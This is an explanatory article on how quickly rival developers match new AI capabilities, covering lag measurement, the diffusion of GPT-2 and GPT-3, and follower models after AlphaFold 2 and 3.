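# How quickly rivals match new AI capabilities, and what past cases say about the spread of hacking ability

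## What it means to match a capability, and how the delay is measured

AI capabilities spread when an ability first shown by one developer's model later appears in other developers' models. Most recorded cases involve large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out longer jobs on a computer. Since the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, rivals have caught up with one new model after another, with delays ranging from weeks to about two years.

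The length of that delay matters to the leading company, which can charge for what nobody else offers, and to anyone who has to prepare for misuse. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. The length of their head start depended on how fast rivals would develop a similar tool. A common view is that rivals follow faster than forecasters expect. Testing that view requires dated forecasts and dated matches, and those dates shift by months depending on the definitions used.

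### Benchmarks, closed models and open weights

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, a model must carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other developers' models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it runs 66 such tasks three times each and uses a program to check whether each attempt passed. The score is the share of attempts that pass. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions with free-form answers, and a second language model judges whether each answer agrees with the correct one. The frontier on a benchmark is the best score any model has reached on it by a given date.

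A benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. According to TechSpot (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a companion test of scientific work. The Beijing company Moonshot AI lists the same model at 57.9% and 40.0% on these tests, in a table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Safety settings alone can also change a result. Claude Mythos 5.1, which AWS (2026) describes as the same underlying model with its full cyber and biology capabilities, scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The 12.6-point difference between the two Terminal-Bench-Science results is larger than the gap between many rivals, so a claim that one model has matched another's score is most reliable when the same tester ran both.

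Developers also differ in whether they release a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service, where it can refuse requests or cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines (Leung 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). The developer cannot recall those copies.

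Even when a model's weights are public, its size and license can limit who uses it. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家 puts the weight files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far more than a home computer can handle. Companies that sell the model to others as a service and take in more than $20 million a year must also sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

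### Three events that pass for catching up

Matching a capability means reaching the same score on the same test, by any method. A match by a closed model adds one more company that sells the capability and has to guard it, while a match by an open-weight model puts the capability outside any company's control. Replication is stricter because it requires rebuilding a particular system by its original method. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counts a replication only if the new model has an identical architecture, is trained from scratch and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

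OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, shows how far apart these events can be. Cottier dates the first better model, Gopher from the London laboratory DeepMind, to seven months later. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. It only just qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks. Cottier also treats OPT-175B as the first equally good open model, although Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose requests it approved. If open-weight means that the weights are available without approval, the open match came later still.

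Replication does not have to come last, and it may never happen. A follower who wants the capability has little reason to copy an old design once a cheaper or better one is available. Most of the GPT-3-like models that Cottier studied came from changes to existing methods, not from attempts to copy GPT-3. The lack of a replication is therefore weak evidence that a capability has not spread.

### Measuring the lag

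The lag is a difference between two dates:

lag = follower's release date − earliest date on which any earlier model reached the follower's score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to open-weight models, with closed models as the leaders. So does Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, whose figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro make a good worked example. Sebastian Raschka took scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale that its makers designed for comparing models released years apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. From September 1 to November 4 is 64 days, and that is the lag at release.

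Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days, for December 3. This and the 64-day figure are both right because they measure different things. The 64 days is one model's lag on the day its weights came out, and it changes only if the testers revise the scores. The 93 days is the lag of the open-weight frontier on December 3. Kimi was still the best open-weight model that day, 29 days after its weights came out, so the open-weight frontier was still at a level that closed models had reached on September 1. This second kind of figure grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An average over calendar days will therefore usually be longer than an average over release days, even when both use the same models.

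Neither figure measures how far open-weight models are behind the best closed model. On December 3 that model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, and the 93 days do not indicate when an open-weight model will reach that score.

The measured delay also depends on the choice of event. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service since October 23. For those twelve days it was in effect a closed model, and as a closed rival it matched Fable 5.1 after 52 days.

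The choice of test also affects the measured delay. In Moonshot's own table, Kimi beats Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 65.7% to 57.9%, but trails it on HLE-Diamond, by 39.4% to 55.1%. On ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, Kimi scored 74.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 83.0%. The 64-day lag is for a broad average of skills and can't be taken as the lag in hacking.

### Putting different tests on one scale

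Models released years apart have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks. Strong models all score close to 100% on the old ones, and weak models all score close to zero on the new ones. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that registers differences only within a limited range. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

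Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1 per point, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, one 20 points above it 88%, and one 50 points above it 99%. Beyond that, even large differences in capability barely change the score.

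A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. This works when enough models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart A and B are, so B's score on the hard test indicates how A would have done there. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

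The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

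Each new batch of results changes the whole fit, so a model's score can change later, along with any lag calculated from it. The scores also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's published table gives GPT-5 a range from about 146 to 158. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch AI randomly resamples its collection of scores many times and refits the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. By that lenient rule, open-weight models were on average four months behind between January and May 2026. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the same data give six months. This two-month difference comes entirely from the definition of "level", which is a good reason to distrust small differences between published lags.

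A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one that tests the understanding of images. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the ECI to IQ and objects that the size of a ten-point step depends on the modelling assumptions. This is a serious problem for statements such as "eight points behind". It is less serious for lags, which depend only on which model scored higher and when. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change that order, though the choice of benchmarks in the index can.

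### When the clock starts

Every lag so far has run from one public release to another. But a capability exists before the public can use it. The developer finishes training, its staff start using the model, the company announces it, and only then, if ever, do customers get access. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The intervals can be long:

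| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2020, the developer's date for the model | December 2021, publication of the paper | 12 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | December 20, 2024, announcement | April 16, 2025, release | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, first internal use | April 7, 2026, announcement | 42 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026, hosted service | November 4, 2026, weights | 12 days |

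Gopher's seven-month lag behind GPT-3 mixes two kinds of date, because it runs from the publication of OpenAI's paper to a point when DeepMind had not yet disclosed its model. From paper to paper, the lag is 19 months. For o3, the choice of starting date can even determine whether a rival counts as behind or ahead. A rival that matched it on March 1, 2025 would have been 71 days behind the announcement and 46 days ahead of the release.

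The delay is harder to measure for Mythos Preview because Anthropic never put it on general sale. It can't be measured from general release, and a comparison limited to publicly available models leaves the model out. Epoch AI warns that such omissions tend to make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Internal use is also an imprecise starting date, because Anthropic's staff received an early version on February 24 that may not yet have reached the scores the company published in April. The end of training would in principle be more precise, but developers seldom disclose it.

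When to start measuring the delay depends on the question. A customer waiting for a cheaper alternative cares about the time between public releases. For someone who must repair software before attackers get an equally capable model, the announcement is a better starting point, because that is when most defenders learn they have work to do. Measuring from the start of internal use gives the fullest account of how long the leader had the capability to itself.

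### What counts as a forecast

A prior estimate is a dated forecast of when a capability will be matched, recorded before anyone announces the match. It must be recorded beforehand because, once a rival has caught up, people easily come to believe that they had expected it, or that nobody had.

A prior estimate can be scored only if it specifies a date, a threshold and a kind of follower. For example, "An open-weight model will score at least 368 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index by June 30, 2027" specifies all three. It also names the version of the index, so that a later revision can't change whether the forecast came true. The error is the actual date minus the forecast date, so a positive error means the follower reached the threshold later than forecast.

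Many published forecasts fall short of this. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their data and projected a capability score of about 4.4 on their original scale by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. That forecast has a date and a threshold, but it covers the best model from any developer, so it predicts progress at the frontier rather than when a rival will catch up. Cottier estimated that if the papers behind GPT-3 had stayed unpublished, another developer would have needed about six months to find the same results independently, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. That estimate specifies a kind of follower and a length of time, but it can't be checked against an actual date because OpenAI did publish the papers.

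## Copying GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

Companies copied one another's products long before language models existed. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reaches competitors. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and the details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Engineers probably pass on some of this information in conversation. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) points out that much of the know-how engineers need never appears in print, and that the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

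Copying a known product still takes time and money. In 1981 Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measured the cost and time of legal imitation for 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the figures for the other 14. On average, copying cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long, as Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not disclose. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

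The 70% figure measures time from when the imitator begins its own research. The lag between the two products also depends on when that research begins, which can matter more than how fast the imitator works. Suppose a company takes 36 months to develop a product, and a rival can copy it in 70% of that time, or about 25 months. If the rival starts on the day the product goes on sale, the lag is 25 months. If it hears of the project 15 months in and starts at once, it finishes in month 40, and the lag is four months.

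### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a paper and a model with 124 million parameters.

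In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. It expected that withholding the full GPT-2 model would limit how many organizations did so at first, and would give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but did not say when it expected others to catch up, so there is no forecast to compare with what happened. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, describes the decision to withhold the model as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

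In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revision of the original decision to withhold the model.

Other groups had caught up well before November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size to the public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had chosen a staged release, as had a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built a similar model called Grover. The ability to build GPT-2 had therefore spread within about six months, but public access came later, partly because other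 developers held their models back.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a full-size replica. It came out between OpenAI's August and November releases, so the lag was six to nine months. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that neither had any experience in language modeling. They took Grover's code, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of its settings. For training data they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, much as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000 in cloud prices.

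It is uncertain how closely the replica matched GPT-2. The students reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it filtered its data, and the students could not get details of the evaluation from the GPT-2 team despite several attempts. The published results do not show whether the replica met Cottier's later 2% standard.

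Gokaslan and colleagues overstated how easy it was to copy GPT-2 when they argued that if two beginners could do it, an overwhelming number of other people could too. The students had donated computing and a working codebase, which the Grover team had not yet announced when OpenAI made its decision in February. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes another attempt that summer, which ran into many problems with Google's AI chips that the documentation did not cover. The author had to solve them by trial and error. The need for this sort of know-how also made some of Mansfield's 48 products expensive to copy.

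It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, others had published larger ones, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI thought text generators would be misused more once their output became more reliable, so GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing. OpenAI did complete its staged release as planned. Stability AI tried a similar release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access through its own service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

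### Why GPT-3 took longer

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and a copy cost millions of dollars. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities cover GPT-3 and eight similar models. The delay after GPT-3's publication in May 2020 depended heavily on who the follower was and what counted as catching up:

| Event | Time since GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|
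| DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model | 7 months |
| The South Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA, the first similar model to become public | 12 months |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | 19 months |
| Meta offers the weights of OPT-175B, an equally good model, to approved researchers | 23 months |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | more than 29 months |

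The last row is based on Cottier's judgment, made with 90% confidence, that no such model existed on November 15, 2022. Anyone could already download BLOOM, a similar model from the BigScience research collaboration, but he did not consider it clearly better than GPT-3. GPT-3 is therefore a case of slow diffusion if we count only models that are open-weight in the strict sense.

Meta spent far less on its copy than OpenAI had spent on the original. Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets, are:

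| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's computing cost about 12% as much as OpenAI's, partly because its NVIDIA A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips used for GPT-3. Cottier also credits published research and free software, which had made the engineering easier. Mansfield reported an average of 65% for copying industrial products, but the two percentages are only loosely comparable. Mansfield's figure includes the cost of factories and the start of marketing, and anyone who waits two years to train a model gets cheaper computing whether or not they are copying.

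Meta spent very little of the 23-month lag working on the model. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days from the start of the project to train the model, then about four months to publish it. The other 16 months or so passed before the project began. Meta could have matched GPT-3 much sooner by starting earlier, though it would have paid more for computing.

### How the capability spread

Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion:

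- Open publication: the developer makes a model, dataset or method public, or allows someone else to.
- Replication: another developer rebuilds a particular model by its original method.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same result independently.

Until May 2022, GPT-3-like models spread mainly through incremental research, in which developers built on earlier work to get new results rather than copying GPT-3. Cottier identified nine models developed this way before OPT-175B. Gopher, for example, was larger than GPT-3, and DeepMind's later Chinchilla used its computing more efficiently. New results like these were easier to publish than a copy of GPT-3 would have been. No developer made the weights of any of the nine models widely available.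 Meta then replicated GPT-3 with OPT-175B and released the model through a limited form of open publication. After that, more people had obtained a GPT-3-like model through publication than had ever built one.

Independent discovery probably played little part, in contrast to the simultaneous discoveries of 2026. If rivals had been working on the same idea independently, at least one would probably have announced a similar model within a year of GPT-3, which is more than enough time to build one, but nobody did. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his analysis because he found no sign that they had mattered.

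A closed model's capabilities can also spread through related work that other groups publish. Smaller models, datasets, software and accounts of methods each make the next copy easier. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. In one case, NVIDIA built a larger model on GPT-2's design and published the training code, Megatron-LM, in September 2019. Meta then used that code for OPT-175B. In another, the Brown students drew on Grover for their replica of GPT-2 and assembled a dataset for it, OpenWebText. People were still downloading OpenWebText almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

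Cottier estimated how much time published code and training settings save groups trying to replicate a model. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, copied many of its settings from OpenAI's paper when it tried to replicate GPT-3, which he estimates saved about one month. He estimates that the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks. These estimates are rough and have wide ranges, but they suggest that published code and settings help small groups most, and that their absence explains only a small part of a two-year delay.

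Secrecy had a larger effect on the dates. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before it published the paper, and could have published four months earlier than it did. He estimates that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. If his guess about GPT-3 is right, the lag from one finished model to the next was about 14 months, twice the lag measured from GPT-3's publication.

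### What slowed followers down and what sped them up

Cottier thinks the cost of computing was the main obstacle. He estimates that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 times. The raw training data cost much less, roughly $660,000. When EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave gave it free computing but could not supply enough chips. The group ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model that was clearly worse than GPT-3.

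The next obstacle was finding skilled staff, because training a model across hundreds of chips involves problems that few people have solved. Money could partly make up for a lack of experience. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and equipment to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failed attempts, and about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them would have been enough.

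Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data they needed. Cottier argues that they were delayed because they didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models would improve as they got larger. GPT-3's success showed both. Once a rival knows that an approach works, it can spend millions of dollars on it with much less risk of getting nothing. Cottier therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up diffusion, ahead of donated computing and free software.

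OpenAI had tried to avoid this publicity. It wrote a deliberately dull paper and published it without the usual blog post. Online searches for GPT-3 stayed at about 1 to 2% of their later peak for about six weeks. They rose sharply in July 2020, when early users began to post demonstrations, including some of the model writing working software. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that his laboratory had already begun to scale up its language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought the work at DeepMind and Google forward by six months.

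The evidence for that guess is thin. His 90% range runs from 1 to 18 months, and he relied on a few interviews and a trend in training costs, according to which GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early. A former Google engineer told him that the model was impressive but not surprising. Proof that something is possible helps a rival most when it already has the means to act on it. Publicity alone cannot have been enough, because Meta had known about GPT-3 for well over a year before it started on OPT-175B.

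### What Cottier expected next

In late 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models than they had in the previous three years. He was right about the direction. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, architecture or training data. But the forecast had no threshold or date, so its accuracy can't be measured.

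He also expected models of GPT-3's level to spread faster as hardware and methods improved. They did, and by 2024 open models had reached even GPT-4's level. Small models also became much easier to train. In May 2024, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes on one server with eight chips (Willison, 2024).

Cottier's account of what limits diffusion has held up less well. He concluded that diffusion is much easier to limit when training is very expensive and developers keep their weights private. Claude Fable 5.1 was expensive and had private weights, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on a broad index after 64 days. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and Cottier warned that he was generalizing from a few cases in one narrow field. But Meta's delay suggests one reason the same barriers might hold rivals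 back for much less time. For most of its 23 months, Meta had not started trying, whereas a developer that is already training its next model when a rival announces a new capability has no such delay.

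## Protein structure prediction after AlphaFold, 2020 to 2026

Meta had to start almost from nothing when it decided to copy GPT-3, but biologists who predict the shapes of proteins had already worked on the problem for decades when DeepMind overtook them in November 2020. One university laboratory came close to DeepMind's accuracy within seven months.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the amino acids is fairly cheap, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years, so researchers try to predict it by computer. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organizers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no contestant can look up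 the answers.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\tfrac{1}{4}\,(P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8)$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured one when a program overlays the two structures. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is about 84. According to Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), random predictions score roughly 20, predictions with the right overall shape score roughly 70, and scores rise above 90 only when the small details are right too.

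At the CASP14 structure prediction contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 and made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. The organizers declared the structure prediction problem solved for single protein chains.

### What researchers expected in 2020

In 2018 AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, predicted a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. He recalls privately thinking that scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s. DeepMind was years ahead of his expectations, but the second-placed group roughly matched them.

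He gave no date by which outsiders would catch up with AlphaFold 2. Neither did *CASP14*, a post that a doctoral student wrote for the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog within days of the result. The student thought DeepMind had revealed "certainly not enough information to attempt to create a similar model", and that its paper would take months, perhaps more than a year. The student underestimated what others could do without the paper, but the prediction is too vague to score.

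A rival had also responded quickly to the first AlphaFold, with which DeepMind won the 2018 contest. Before the next contest, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built trRosetta, which was smaller and more accurate than that first AlphaFold.

### RoseTTAFold and OpenFold

Baker's laboratory came second in 2020. Its researchers had only DeepMind's conference presentation to work from. AlQuraishi criticized the presentation as almost devoid of detail, but it revealed the main ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five of these ideas and describes how the researchers tried different combinations until they arrived at a system called RoseTTAFold.

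RoseTTAFold starts by collecting related proteins from other organisms and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. The network then processes the aligned sequences, a table of distances between pairs of amino acids, and the chain's coordinates in space all at the same time. It passes information between the three, so the estimated coordinates can correct the distances and vice versa. Baek and colleagues understood AlphaFold 2 to work out the coordinates only after it had finished with the sequences and distances.

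The laboratory had far less computing power than DeepMind. Its chips could not hold a large protein in memory during training, so the researchers trained the network on pieces totalling 260 amino acids and later averaged the predictions. After a database search of about an hour and a half, the finished system could predict the backbone of a protein with fewer than 400 amino acids in about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card. DeepMind had used several chips for days on a single prediction.

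Baek and colleagues posted their results in June 2021, six to seven months after the 2020 contest. They reported that their method was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the contest's proteins, but clearly better than every other group's entry that they compared it with. Starkville Daily News carried a story headlined "Researchers match DeepMind's AlphaFold2 protein folding power", though the method had only come close. The researchers also entered the method in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, where it beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. AlphaFold 2 was not yet available to the public, so that result doesn't measure the gap between the two.

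RoseTTAFold was still accurate enough to be useful. Researchers can use a predicted shape to interpret X-ray measurements of a protein, but only if the prediction is quite close to the truth. Baek and colleagues tried this on four sets of measurements that earlier attempts had failed to solve. They solved all four with RoseTTAFold's predictions and none with trRosetta's. For this job, a rival model had to reach a certain level of accuracy but did not have to match AlphaFold.

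DeepMind published its paper and released AlphaFold 2 on July 15, 2021, 227 days after the contest. Anyone could then download the full capability, which Cottier calls open publication. Others could run the model, but the release did not include the code for training it. AlQuraishi had long wanted to keep academic research competitive. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts that in 2018 he worried industrial laboratories would leave academics "mere breadcrumbs". His group and its partners wrote their own training code and used it to train a copy, OpenFold, from scratch.

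OpenFold, a replication of AlphaFold 2, came out in mid-2022, about 19 months after the CASP14 contest, and was about as accurate as the original. Most biologists did not need to wait for it because they could already use AlphaFold 2. It mainly helped researchers who wanted to change the system or retrain it on other data.

### Copying AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. At first outsiders could use it only through a web server. DeepMind said this balanced access for research against its commercial interests, according to Human Progress. After scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the model within six months. It released the code on November 11, 2024, for non-commercial use only, and users had to apply for the trained parameters,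 according to a notice to users of a molecular graphics program (Goddard 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

Four other developers published models of the same kind in 2024. The last column of the table gives their success rates on a later test of antibodies, which are immune proteins that bind to a specific target. Aureka AI Research built the test from 164 recently published structures and used it to compare its own model with others (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, 2026). A prediction counts as correct if it scores above 0.23 on DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely the predicted contact between two molecules matches the measured one.

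| Model | Developer | First published | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Correct antibody predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 3 | not in the test |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | October 2024 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | 25.0% |
| Protenix | ByteDance | November 2024 | 6 | 50.0% (a later version, v1) |

A small team of doctoral students developed Boltz-1 in four months. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* says that it was as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a diverse set of predictions. On that evidence, Boltz-1 lagged AlphaFold 3 by six months. Unlike AlphaFold 3, it had no restriction on commercial use.

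The followers were much further behind on antibodies. Isomorphic Labs (2026) later tested AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, on 334 unfamiliar antibody structures and counted only high-quality predictions, those with a DockQ score above 0.8. It says its own new system made 2.3 times as many of these as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. By those figures, AlphaFold 3 made between eight and nine times as many as Boltz-2, which came out a year later. Isomorphic had a commercial interest in the comparison, but *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) also finds that AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structure better than the Boltz models.

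Boltz-2 can predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, which AlphaFold 3 does not do directly. Its developers trained it for this on 1.2 million measurements of binding strength. A drug designer might reasonably prefer Boltz-2 even though its structures are less accurate than AlphaFold 3's.

Open models did not overtake AlphaFold 3 at predicting antibody structures until 2026. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives results for three of them on two sets of antibody structures. The second set is meant to exclude structures that resemble the models' training data.

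| Model | Date | FoldBench | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | April 2026 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | June 2026 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE v1 | July 2026 | 76.1% | 64.5% |

Tamarind sells access to these models, and it took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications instead of running the model again. The leads of about 20 points or more on FoldBench, which has 172 antibody contacts, are probably too large to result from chance or small differences in set-up. The leads of four or five points on the stricter test are less certain. If we accept them, the lag on antibodies was about 25 months, about four times the six months that MIT's broader comparison suggests.

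The AlphaFold 3 case also includes a forecast that proved too early. In late 2024, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* predicted that AlQuraishi's group would release a fully open model, OpenFold3, by the end of the year. The group was experienced, well known and already working on the model, but launched it 301 days after that, on October 28, 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Even then, OpenFold3 was only close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025), and it scored 21.9% on Aureka's antibody test, less than Boltz-1.

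Many groups had no pressing need for a copy. At the 2024 contest, CASP16, most entrants built some version of AlphaFold into their own methods. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych et al., 2025) reports that in most categories the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes slightly better than methods built on AlphaFold 2, but that the difference disappeared when researchers used extra computing to generate very many candidate structures with the older model. Neither approach solved the hardest cases. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets in the complexes category were highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right.

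### The closed systems of 2026

Isomorphic Labs announced its drug design engine, IsoDDE, on February 10, 2026, but kept the model and method to itself. IsoDDE was right about 50% of the time on the most unfamiliar combinations of proteins and small molecules in a public benchmark, compared with about 23% for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic also says that IsoDDE predicts binding strength more accurately than physics-based simulations, which are slow and expensive. AlQuraishi called it an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, but added that outsiders knew nothing of the details.

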